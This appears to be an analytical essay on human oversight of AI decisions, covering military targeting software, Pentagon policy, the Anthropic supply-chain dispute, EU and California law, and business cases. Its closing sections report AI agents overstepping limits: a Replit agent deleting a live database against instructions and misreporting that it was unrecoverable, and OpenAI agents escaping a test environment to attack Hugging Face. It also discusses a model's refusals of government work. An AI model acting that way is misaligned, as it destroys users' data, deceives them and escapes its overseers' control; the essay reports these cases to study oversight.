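Having officers write down their own judgement before they see the machine's leaves a useful record. If an officer writes "crane" and then approves a strike on a "launcher", an investigator can see the change and ask about it. But an officer who has to judge every file unaided saves no time on that judgement. A headquarters could require this step only for a random sample of files, or for every target near homes and schools.

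### A second reviewer and a different task

None of these experiments tested a second human reviewer. As the Minab record showed, another check adds little if it relies on the same file. The first reviewer's approval could also sway the second. West Point cadets changed their answers about as often for a human analyst as for an algorithm. In an earlier medical experiment by Gaube and colleagues, cited in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026), wrong advice reduced accuracy whether it was labeled as coming from a human or an AI.

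The second reviewer should therefore start from the original evidence, without seeing the software's label or the first reviewer's decision. However, in a 20-person cell handling 1,000 recommendations an hour, reviewing each one twice would cut the time per review from 72 seconds to 36, so it may be better to review half as many targets, with two people checking each.

Another option is to stop asking the person to repeat the machine's work. Vaccaro and colleagues' 2026 analysis compared people working with AI to people alone, and to whichever of the two did better alone. On both comparisons, experiments that divided a job between people and AI had better results than those that didn't. They warn that this doesn't establish cause, and their 2024 analysis found only three experiments that had assigned separate parts of a task in advance. But dividing the work fits the need for independent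 information. The software could search the images for vehicles while the officer found out who works at the warehouse and whether they will be there tonight.

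## Military rules, the laws of war and supplier contracts

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomy covers weapons. Maven is not a weapon, so the policy has no instructions for officers checking its recommendations. The laws of war apply to any attack that follows, but they set no accuracy standard for the software. In 2025 and 2026, some of the most specific limits on military use of a leading language model came from its supplier, Anthropic. The Pentagon responded by banning Anthropic's products from its work.

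### Directive 3000.09

The Defense Department issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The revised version, still in force in spring 2026, requires developers to design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

This standard is weaker than requiring a human in the loop, a phrase the directive doesn't use, and it doesn't ban autonomous weapons. A 2018 government white paper called "appropriate" a flexible term, because the right level of judgement differs between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of the same weapon. The judgement can also come well before the weapon fires, when a commander decides where, when and why to use it. A commander might meet the standard by sending a drone to attack any tank it finds in an empty stretch of desert over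 the next two hours, even though nobody will see the tanks before the drone fires.

The directive is stricter about what happens before a weapon reaches the field. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before the military fields them. The deputy secretary of defense can waive this review if there is an urgent military need. Testers must show that the weapon works against an enemy who adapts and stays within the time and area the commander intended. If the weapon can't stay within those limits, it must stop or prompt the operator for more input. Changes to how the weapon operates, including those caused by machine learning, require new tests.

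None of this covers software that only gives advice. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, attribute this gap to the flawed assumption that software preserves human judgement if it influences the use of force but doesn't carry it out. The directive required no new tests when the Pentagon moved Maven from Claude to other models in 2026, though it would have required them for a comparable change to an autonomous weapon.

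A single click can therefore change which rules apply. A weapon whose software picks a target and fires is autonomous and normally needs both rounds of approval. If the same software picks the target but an officer clicks "approve", the officer has formally selected the target. The missile is then at most semi-autonomous, so it generally doesn't need the senior review, however little the officer knew about the target.

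Congress has mostly asked for information about autonomous weapons. The Pentagon must notify the defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive and report every year until 2029 on the autonomous weapons it approves and deploys. The 2026 defence authorisation act, the annual law that sets military policy, added a duty to report waivers. These duties would make it hard for the Pentagon to loosen the rules without Congress knowing, but they don't prevent it from loosening them.

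### The 2026 strategy and new legislation

In January 2026 Hegseth issued a strategy for an "AI-first" military. One of its projects, Agent Network, is meant to develop AI agents for battle management and decision support, from planning campaigns to carrying out the steps that lead to a strike. Agents may not yet do all of this work.

In February 2026, the office meant to oversee responsible use had filled only three of its ten authorised posts, according to a Government Accountability Office report of 14 October cited in Young Journalists Club's *هشدار سنتکام نشان میدهد خطر هوش مصنوعی، ساخت مدارک سفارشی*. The council that coordinates this work also had no charter setting out its members' responsibilities or how often it should meet. Young Journalists Club is an Iranian outlet and not neutral about the Pentagon, but it acknowledges that the vacancies don't prove that any targeting system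 ran without supervision.

Section 1533 of the 2026 authorisation act provides for a Pentagon team to develop a standard framework for assessing AI models. This could eventually produce a common test, which would be valuable even if the results stayed classified, because the public figures on Maven's accuracy are old and leave out most of what a commander would need to know. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want more testing of targeting software in the meantime, since the military is already using it.

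The Pentagon's policy on civilian harm applies however staff found the target, including with decision-support tools. The department's inspector general reviewed the policy in May 2026, after Hegseth had cut the teams that help carry it out.

*Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (Wilbanks and Chappell, 2026) describes later efforts in the Senate to further restrict how the Pentagon develops and uses AI in its operations, but finds that important gaps in protecting civilians remain. Another Senate bill deals with incident reporting by the Pentagon's large AI suppliers.

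Congress can also question officials without passing a law. *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026), published the day before the November elections, lists questions on AI targeting and civilian protection. The rate at which officers reject Maven's recommendations would be especially useful to know. A rate near zero would give Congress a reason to test whether officers approve files without reading them, though it wouldn't prove that they do.

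### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

The laws of war bind the people who plan an attack or decide on it, whatever software they use. The main rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States never ratified it but accepts the basic principles of distinction, proportionality and precautions as binding.

Under the rule of distinction, a commander may direct attacks only at combatants and military objects. An AI recommendation is one piece of evidence about whether a target qualifies. If Maven labels a vehicle a launcher with 85% confidence, the law sets no percentage for deciding whether that is enough. Lawyers generally ask what a reasonable commander would have concluded from the information reasonably available at the time.

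This standard sensibly protects honest mistakes, since no army could fight if every wrong identification were a crime. But a reasonable commander also needs to know what the score means. A commander who relied on a program's score despite knowing that the program was as overconfident as the Air Force's in 2021 would have a poor defence. If nobody had told the commander, the defence would be better, and more of the fault would lie with the people who supplied the program without testing it properly.

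Even when the target is military, the rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage the commander anticipates. Software can estimate the number of civilian deaths, but it can't calculate whether they are excessive, because there is no agreed way to weigh civilian deaths against, for example, the destruction of a command post.

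An estimate of civilian harm can also mislead if it assumes that the software has identified the target correctly. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a building is a command post with four civilians nearby, and a 10% chance that it is a bakery with 30 people inside. If the strike would kill all the civilians in either case, the expected number of civilian deaths is

$$0.9\times 4+0.1\times 30=6.6$$

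A program that assumes the building is a command post would show the officer an estimate of only four deaths. The average of 6.6 deaths doesn't settle whether the attack is lawful either. A 10% chance of bombing a bakery may be serious enough that the commander must resolve the doubt before weighing anything else.

The duty to take precautions applies most directly to how a commander uses a recommendation. Planners must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, choose weapons and tactics that reduce civilian harm, and call off the attack if it becomes clear that they were wrong. "Feasible" means roughly what is practical in the circumstances, including the military situation. The UN mission's finding on Minab concerned the duty to verify.

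Better software can make the duty to check targets stricter in practice. If a recent photograph of a building used to take a day to obtain, a commander under attack might reasonably have gone without it. If Maven can show one in two minutes, not looking is much harder to justify, especially since a building can't move. A force that uses AI to find targets faster but not to check them faster may therefore be in a weaker legal position than one that has no AI.

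What the officer asks the software to do also matters. Young Journalists Club relays a warning from Andrew Moore, Central Command's first AI adviser. In his example, someone suspects a house in a civilian area, thinks a black pickup parked nearby has a military connection, and asks an AI to find evidence for the theory. Within seconds the AI might return 15,000 items that seem to support it, and even if it invented none of them, the house could still be the wrong one.

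A large enough database can produce that many matches by chance. If the software searched 150 million records and one in 10,000 happened to fit the theory, it would return 15,000 matches for an ordinary family's house. Many of the matches might also come from the same original report. To verify the target, the officer would have to ask what the data would look like if the house were civilian, and search for that as well.

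The law is less clear about punishment. Convicting a person of a war crime usually requires proof of their state of mind, such as intent or, in some courts, recklessness. An officer who honestly trusted a bad recommendation may not be guilty of any crime, even if the state failed in its duty to verify the target. Holding anyone responsible would be even harder if several people had relied on the software and on one another.

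### Nuclear weapons and the 2023 declaration

Governments have been clearest about human control over nuclear weapons. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France pledged to keep humans in control of, and involved in, all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions to use them. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

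The 2022 wording is broader because it also covers actions that inform the decision. A president could keep full control of the decision, as Biden and Xi agreed, while a language model wrote the assessment of the enemy's intentions and the three options to choose from. The 2022 pledge would also require human involvement in the critical parts of that work, though it doesn't specify how much. Both are political promises, and neither includes a way to check whether governments keep them.

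The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in February 2023, covers decision support as well as weapons. Governments that endorse it agree that senior officials should oversee high-consequence uses, that staff should learn the limits of the systems and the risk of automation bias, and that the military should be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The declaration isn't legally binding. More than 50 countries had endorsed it by the end of 2024, but neither China nor Russia has endorsed it.

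### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

A binding treaty may still come out of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which already restricts weapons such as incendiary bombs and blinding lasers. Its members have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years. At a review conference in Geneva that ended on 21 November 2026, they agreed to spend another two years developing an international instrument. A group of government experts will draft it and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

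UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted a binding agreement in 2026. Before the conference, seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed opening negotiations on rules to limit killing by machines without human control or accountability, but the proposal failed. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding measures, according to The Express Tribune's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026). In October, 163 states had supported a UN resolution calling for an instrument, but the convention works by consensus, so a few countries can block what most others want.

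Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible. Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute complained that states had agreed to talk for a fourteenth year while the weapons were already in use. The new mandate goes further than another round of discussion because the experts are now supposed to produce a text, but the governments that opposed binding rules in 2026 can do so again in 2028.

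The ICRC wants a treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and restricts the rest. Even this treaty might not cover Maven, because a person approves each strike. It could also encourage armies to describe a system as decision support and add an approval step, unless it defined what the approver had to know and do.

### Anthropic's two limits

No American law or treaty bans fully autonomous weapons, so a supplier's contract could be stricter than the law. The Pentagon began using Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy written for government, according to Anthropic's account in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. In September 2025 the department insisted that the model be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans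 and lethal autonomous warfare.

Anthropic had different reasons for the two limits. It objected to mass surveillance because AI could threaten Americans' privacy on a large scale, and a more accurate model might make that threat worse. PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026) recounts that the company objected to autonomous weapons because current frontier models aren't reliable enough to select and engage targets without human involvement. In a public statement in late February, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day be important for national defence and offered to help the department make them more reliable, so this limit could end if the evidence about reliability changed.

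The results on AI agents support Anthropic's claim about reliability, but they come from office and software tasks. Nobody has published tests of Claude selecting targets in a real war. A weapon also might not use a language model to choose its targets. A small image-recognition program trained on tanks might do that job better, and Anthropic's claim about frontier models barely applies to such a program.

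The Pentagon had a different worry about reliability, that Claude might refuse lawful work. According to PJ Media, a conservative commentary site, the appeals court's record describes Claude refusing some government requests involving threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted material about violence. Anthropic developed a separate version, Claude Gov, to handle more national security work, but kept its two limits. A later disagreement over a sensitive military operation overseas increased the Pentagon's concern.

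An armed force can reasonably worry about refusals. If an analyst asks for a summary of intercepted threats during an attack and the model refuses because the text is violent, people could die. But most of those refusals don't seem to have come from either of the two limits. Dropping the ban on autonomous weapons wouldn't make a model more likely to summarise a violent message.

In February 2026 President Trump and Hegseth accused Anthropic of endangering national security. On 4 March Hegseth formally designated the company a supply-chain risk, which barred defence contractors from using its products in their work for the department. The war with Iran was then in its first week, and the military was reportedly using Claude in Maven to help select targets.

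It is odd for the Pentagon to call Claude an urgent risk while using it in a war. The Pentagon could answer that this dependence was the problem, because a supplier whose software is part of the targeting process has great influence over what the military can do, and replacing the software takes months. That would explain why the department wants to replace Claude, but not, by itself, why a contractor's engineers shouldn't use it to write code.

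### Two courts and two statutes

Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two laws, and the courts reached opposite results.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court, San Francisco | Federal appeals court, Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
| Who can be a supply-chain risk | An adversary that may sabotage or maliciously subvert government systems | Any person able to deny, disrupt or otherwise manipulate how the technology operates |
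| Ruling | August 2026: designation unlawful | 25 September 2026: designation upheld, 2–1 |
| Latest reported position | Ruling still in effect in late September | Request for a rehearing undecided on 20 November |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech. She wrote that the government wanted "to make a public example" of the company for criticising it, and had no articulable reason to think that Anthropic would sabotage its model. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* quotes both her decision and the later dissent in Washington.

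The Washington judges disagreed over the word "manipulate", which to most people suggests something underhand. The majority read "otherwise manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control", which also covers a company that openly builds restrictions into its product. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to block national security work the department considered authorised and necessary. The judges had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", but thought them irrelevant, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

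Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" isn't the kind of risk that lets the government blacklist a company under this law. Anthropic argues similarly in its 13 October petition for a rehearing, saying that the majority turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor.

That may be an exaggeration, but it isn't baseless. Suppose a company sells the Army trucks with a speed limiter and discloses it. On the majority's reading, the company controls how the trucks operate, and having good reasons for the limiter would be no defence. The Army would still have to show that the limiter created a risk to national security, which would be difficult for most trucks. It could be much easier for AI models, which developers routinely train to refuse some requests.

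Anthropic also argues that Hegseth skipped the notice and chance to respond that the law requires. The majority considered any such failures harmless because a hearing wouldn't have changed his decision. This is the weakest part of the ruling, because a hearing might have established which refusals worried the department and whether Anthropic could fix them. The certainty that an official would ignore a company's response is also a poor reason not to ask for one.

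On 18 November, the government asked the full court to reject the petition, saying the case raises no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, but they show that the court is willing to reverse such rulings.

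The September decision lets the Pentagon bar Claude from its own work and from the work contractors do for it, while other federal agencies can still use Claude. Neither ruling decided whether a language model is reliable enough to run a weapon.

### What other suppliers accepted

Other suppliers accepted the Pentagon's terms, at least one with conditions. xAI agreed in February 2026 to let the military use Grok for all lawful purposes in classified systems. At the end of that month, OpenAI announced an agreement that also allowed all lawful purposes, on the condition that its system would not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control.

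OpenAI's condition on autonomous weapons depends on Pentagon policy. Directive 3000.09 requires appropriate levels of human judgement, which can be less than human control over each strike. The Pentagon can also rewrite the directive, which could weaken the condition without any change to the contract. OpenAI also said it would provide its models only through the cloud and keep its own safety systems in place. Those measures make it harder to put a model inside a drone, but a drone with a working data link could still receive instructions from a model in the cloud.

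Anthropic's refusal led the Pentagon to replace Claude in Maven with other companies' models, but there is no public evidence that it changed how much the military relied on language models.

### Who should set the limits

The Pentagon's broader argument is that an elected government, acting within the law, should decide what the military does, not a software company. Few people would want a missile manufacturer to approve each target. Voters can't remove Anthropic's board the way they can remove a president. A company could also change its terms during a war, or apply them according to its own political views.

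This is a strong argument against letting a vendor veto military operations. It is weaker against a vendor's claim that its product doesn't work well enough for a particular job, because a government's being elected doesn't affect how accurate the software is. A helicopter manufacturer that knows its rotor fails above a certain altitude should say so, even if the Army would like to fly higher. Normally the manufacturer would publish the limit and let the Army take the risk, whereas Anthropic wanted something closer to locking the controls to prevent the helicopter from flying above it.

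Anthropic's supporters could reply that a warning wouldn't be enough. A bad autonomous strike mostly endangers civilians, who have no say in the contract, and staff under pressure to produce targets may ignore a warning about average error rates. The Pentagon could answer that this is a reason for Congress to pass a law, since a rule in one company's contract stops applying when the military changes supplier. I find that answer persuasive, but Congress has barely started work on such a law.

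If the government may choose its tools, it can stop buying Claude, but that principle doesn't support everything the Pentagon did. Whether the Pentagon should also stop contractors from using Claude in their work for the department depends on whether that use really threatens military systems.

### The approval button

Since the Pentagon won't let vendors set the limits and Congress has set few, much depends on the person who approves each strike. At a hearing of the House of Representatives' human rights commission on 16 September 2026, witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control of AI-enabled decisions, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). Young Journalists Club reports that one witness, a researcher in AI governance, said that an approval button doesn't prove effective human control.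 If the software produces recommendations faster than an operator can examine them, approval may become a formality, especially when one person works with several AI systems at once.

The witnesses' criticism fits the evidence that reviewers can accept wrong advice even when they have time to check it. It is also hard to answer from the military's own records, because a log of 500 approvals and no rejections in a day could come from excellent software or from an officer who read none of the files. To tell which, someone would have to know how long the officer spent on each file and what else the officer looked at, or test the officer with a few wrong recommendations in practice runs.

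Officials and suppliers reply that people select and approve the targets and that commanders remain responsible for the results. They are right about the law. Software can't be put on trial, and an officer who relies on its output still has a duty to verify the target.

But responsibility improves decisions only if commanders have the means to decide well and expect someone to examine the result. Artillery commanders are responsible for where their shells land, and armies give them tables showing how far the shells are likely to scatter. There is no public equivalent for Maven's recommendations. The Pentagon has not released its inquiry into Minab, so other commanders can't learn from it which checks failed, and the families of the dead can't tell whether anyone was held responsible.

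Moore, the Central Command adviser, has argued that AI's speed should give people more time for judgement rather than replace it, and that officers should be able to trace the evidence behind a recommendation and compare independent sources. War on the Rocks' *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* goes further, arguing that Western militaries can't keep their present form of oversight at machine speed and will have to redesign it. Allied governments should agree which judgements must stay human before the systems are fully integrated, because it is harder to return a judgement to people once a headquarters has organised its work around the software.

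### Extending the directive to advice

Rosen and Anderson-Samways propose updating Directive 3000.09 to cover decision-support systems. The military would name one person in the chain of command as accountable for each engagement in which AI generated the target or recommended lethal force. Operators would carefully review each AI-generated target at each stage of the targeting cycle. The Pentagon would keep logs and readable records of the software's reasoning, and lawyers would review the systems as they review new weapons.

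A small cell could not carefully review 1,000 recommendations an hour at every stage, but a larger staff could have reviewed the targets in the Iran campaign, which struck about 13,000 in 38 days. Spending 20 minutes on each target at each of five stages would take about 21,700 hours, or 570 hours a day, which is 57 people working ten hours each. Reviewing three candidates for every target struck would take about 170 people. This is many more than the 20 in the XVIII Airborne Corps' exercises, but far fewer than the 2,000 used in 2003.

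The calculation leaves out urgent targets, which may move before the fifth review. Trained people may also be scarce. The directive could allow shorter checks for a launcher that is about to fire and require the full sequence for buildings. In light of Minab, requiring a check against a separate source would probably help more than a fifth review.

Naming an accountable person would help investigators, who otherwise have to work out which of several officers made the decision. But that person could also become a scapegoat. If a captain is accountable for 300 targets a day but can't slow the pace or ask for a new photograph, the rule would identify someone to blame without making the strikes safer. The named person should therefore have the authority to stop the process.

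A language model's written reasoning can look convincing without accurately describing how the model reached its answer. This is presumably why Rosen and Anderson-Samways ask for "faithful" reasoning records and want suppliers to declare the limits of what they can explain. A plain list of the data behind each recommendation, with dates, may be more useful. In a case like Minab, it could show an officer that a building's classification was ten years old.

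Legal review is difficult in practice because the software changes so often. Lawyers can review a missile once and expect it to behave much the same for years, but Maven's language models changed within months in 2026. A sensible rule would require new tests whenever the model changes, as the directive already does for weapons, and allow a shorter review if the results stay close to the old ones.

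They also call for training operators, commanders and technical staff in how these systems fail, and for research on making the systems harder to attack. One idea is to test the systems on simulated military ranges, under time pressure and in situations that could escalate.

Their proposal for purchasing standards bears on the dispute with Anthropic. The Pentagon would set its own requirements for how reliable a system must be, how well it must resist manipulation and how closely it must follow commanders' intent, and suppliers would have to meet them. An elected government would then set the limits, as the Pentagon wants, and it would also have to decide, before buying a model, how many wrong targets it would accept.

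## Human approval in business

Businesses already let software make huge numbers of decisions that nobody reviews. When a shopper taps a bank card, a program approves or declines the payment in a second or two, and a person usually steps in only if the customer complains or the program refers the case. Banks accept that some of these decisions will be wrong, because most of the mistakes are small and customers report many of them. Firms that use AI agents now have to decide which other decisions they can treat this way.

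The answer depends mainly on what an error would cost, whether the firm could undo it, and how soon anyone would notice.

| Decision | Cost of an error | Can the firm undo it? | When would someone notice? | Reasonable arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forwarding a customer's email to a department | A few hours' delay | Yes | Usually the same day | AI acts alone |
| Refunding $30 | $30 | Seldom worth trying | Perhaps never, without an audit | AI acts alone and staff check a sample |
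| Changing the firm's software | From nothing to a shutdown | Usually, by restoring the old version | Within minutes for a crash, months for a hidden flaw | Automated tests, plus a person for risky changes |
| Dismissing an employee | Someone's livelihood | Only partly | When the employee challenges it | A person investigates first |
| Deleting customer records | Possibly the whole business | Only with a backup | Usually at once | A person approves, and the agent has no access until then |

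Being able to undo an error helps only if someone finds it in time. A shop can correct a wrong price in a minute, but if the mistake costs $200 an hour and nobody checks until the end of a 60-hour weekend, the shop loses $12,000.

Some firms have removed human review from work that other firms check closely. The software company StrongDM tells its coding agents that "Code must not be reviewed by humans", according to *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026). Supporters of this approach think human review prevents companies from getting the full benefit of AI, while other developers think a person must stay accountable at every step.

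### An agent that handles refunds

Suppose an online shop uses an AI agent to answer refund requests. Paying a member of staff to review a request costs $4, the agent wrongly approves 3% of requests, and a reviewer catches half of those mistakes. Reviewing a $100 refund then saves an average of $1.50, which is less than the review costs. If $r$ is the cost of a review, $p$ the share of requests that the agent wrongly approves and $c$ the share of those errors that the reviewer catches, review pays for itself when the refund is larger than

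$$L=\frac{r}{pc}$$

In this example the break-even point is about $267, so the shop might let the agent pay refunds of up to $250 and send larger requests to a person. If the agent's error rate fell to 1%, the break-even point would rise to $800. If instead the reviewers were careless and caught only 10% of the errors, it would rise to about $1,333.

Refund size alone can't determine which requests need review, because some requests are much more likely to be wrong than others. If 30% of requests from customers with several recent claims are wrong, reviewing those requests is worthwhile above about $27. The shop should therefore refer a $40 request from someone making a fifth claim this month, but can automatically pay $200 to a customer who has made one claim in ten years. It should also refer any request that mentions an injury or a lawyer, since the refund may be the smallest part of the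 cost.

A dishonest customer who discovers the $250 limit could make six claims of $240. The shop can prevent this by also limiting the total paid to each customer. A daily limit protects against a fault in the agent. If refunds normally come to $8,000 a day, the payment system could stop at $12,000 and alert a manager. An agent that suddenly approved every claim would then lose the shop at most $12,000 that day. These limits belong in the payment software, so that a customer can't get around them by persuading the agent.

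When the agent refers a $600 request to a human reviewer, it can gather the order, the delivery record and the customer's photographs. The reviewer should see these originals as well as the agent's summary, and might call the warehouse to ask whether the returned box arrived.

Mistakes in the customer's favour are harder to find because people who get money they weren't owed rarely complain, while people who are wrongly refused a refund often do. If the shop makes 10,000 automatic refunds a month and checks 200 at random, it should find about six errors if the error rate is 3% and about 20 if the rate has risen to 10%. It could also let customers appeal any refusal to a person, since some will give up if the only reply comes from the agent.

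### European law on automated decisions

A shop can choose its own refund limits, but the law restricts the automation of some more serious decisions. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied in the European Union since May 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. This can cover a refused loan, but almost certainly not a refused $30 refund.

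Article 22 allows a fully automated decision if it is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. When a firm relies on a contract or on consent, it must still let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. A reviewer may therefore get involved only after the software has decided and the person has asked. European regulators' guidance says that reviewers need the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. Article 22 still applies if a reviewer routinely signs off the software's results.

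In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice went further in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-rating company. It ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score when deciding whether to grant a loan. Under the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, by contrast, an officer's click is enough to change a weapon's category.

The EU's AI Act regulates the design of "high-risk" systems, which include many of those used in hiring, credit scoring and medical devices. Its *Article 14* requires suppliers to build these systems so that a person can monitor them, interpret and override their output, and stop them safely. The people assigned to oversee a system must be able to understand its limits and "remain aware" of automation bias. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, at least two competent people must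 separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though national or EU law can exempt police and border authorities.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires firms using high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These cover much of what a reviewer needs, but reviewers who know about automation bias may still be affected by it.

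Neither duty applies yet. The rules for uses such as hiring and credit scoring were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that came into force on 27 July postponed them, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. They now start on 2 December 2027, and the rules for AI in regulated products such as medical devices start on 2 August 2028. The Council of the European Union (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and national authorities that weren't ready.

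The EU's AI Act wouldn't cover a European version of Maven, because the act excludes systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", as quoted in Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception*. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 24* reproduces the act's justification, which is partly that international law is a more appropriate framework for military AI. Because the exemption covers only exclusive use, a face-recognition program sold to both an army and an airport would still have to comply at the airport.

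### California's law on dismissals

On 30 September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed the No Robo Bosses Act, which stops employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (2026), from the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, describes it as the first such law in the United States. It takes effect on 1 July 2027, according to National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'*, though another law-firm summary gives 1 January.

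If an employer relies "primarily" on the software, a person must corroborate the result. The reviewer can use the data behind the software's output or other evidence, such as personnel files, examples of the employee's work or interviews with witnesses. If the reviewer can't corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer can't use it. The employer must also tell the employee in writing that it relied mainly on software and that a person corroborated the result. The employee can then ask for a description of the data about them that the software used.

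This is more demanding than requiring someone to click "approve", because the reviewer has to find support for the decision. But the reviewer may rely on the same evidence as the software. National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* gives the example of software that reads timecards and flags an employee as chronically absent. A reviewer checks the employee's file and finds that the person is on protected leave. A reviewer who looked only at the timecards would have confirmed the mistake, since the employee really was absent. The reviewers of the Minab file may have made the same kind of error. An employer could avoid it by requiring evidence that the software didn't use.

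The law doesn't define "primarily", so courts will probably have to define it. It also leaves out hiring and promotion. Newsom vetoed a broader bill in 2025 that would have covered both. A separate California law, AB 1979, bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgement, according to PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human*.

None of these provisions requires a firm to measure how many errors its reviewers catch, so a firm could give them the right training and powers and still not know whether they ever stop a bad decision.

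### Air Canada's chatbot

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. But the chatbot also linked to a page with the airline's policy, which didn't allow customers to apply after travelling. Air Canada refused to pay him the difference.

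Moffatt took Air Canada to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In February 2024 the tribunal rejected this, found that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and ordered it to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

Air Canada needed to check that its chatbot's answers matched its current policy. Having a person approve every answer would defeat the purpose of a chatbot, but the airline could have made it show the exact policy text for questions about money. It could also have tested the chatbot with a few hundred questions whenever a policy changed. The tribunal didn't establish what kind of software the chatbot used, so the case provides little evidence about how reliable language models are. It does show that a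 business can be liable for the information its software gives customers.

### Deloitte's invented references

In 2025 the consulting firm Deloitte charged Australia's employment department about A$440,000 for a review of the computer system that helps penalise welfare recipients who miss their obligations. Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that the published report cited research that didn't exist. The report also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. In October Deloitte issued a corrected version, in which it disclosed that it had used a language model. It also agreed to refund the last instalment of its fee.

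Nobody had opened all the references. At five minutes each, a junior employee could have looked up 140 references in under 12 hours, a small cost on a contract of that size. The department also accepted the report, so the false references got past reviewers at two organisations. The reviewers may have read it for its argument and assumed someone else had checked the sources. The department said the corrections didn't change the report's substance or recommendations. That may be true, but readers couldn't tell which other parts nobody had checked.

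### The database that Replit's agent deleted

In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. By his account, he had told the agent to make no further changes without permission, but it deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. The agent then told him he couldn't restore the data, but he tried and succeeded.

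Lemkin's instruction was clear, but no technical barrier stopped the agent from running the command on the live data, so he depended on it to obey. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and said the company would automatically separate test databases from live ones. The company was also working on a mode in which users could plan with the agent without letting it change anything.

The case also shows why a firm shouldn't rely on an agent's account of its own mistake. If Lemkin had believed the agent, he might have given up on data he could recover in a few minutes.

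### OpenAI's agents in July 2026

A more serious failure occurred at OpenAI in 2026. Between 11 and 13 July, during a test of their hacking abilities, its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to its August incident report, OpenAI did not identify its own agents as the probable source until 20 July.

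The test environment should have kept the agents away from outside systems, and monitoring should have alerted someone as soon as they got out. An approval button would have helped little, because the agents never asked for permission to attack anyone. OpenAI says the agents had compromised its own research infrastructure. It says it temporarily shut down the service it used for training and restored it with significant additional restrictions. It also paused some training for two weeks.

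If a leading AI developer took about a week to trace an attack to its own agents, an ordinary business should be cautious about assuming it would notice faster. The comparison isn't exact, since few businesses ask their agents to practise hacking.

### How often people still have to step in

OpenAI's researchers use agents heavily but still supervise them. By mid-August 2026, its research organisation was running 3.1 working days of agent time for every working day of human labour. OpenAI reported in September that, over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. If the success rate for such tasks was 35%, the October figure given earlier, agents completed fewer than 18 in 100 without help. The success rate was lower earlier in the year, so the share was probably smaller.

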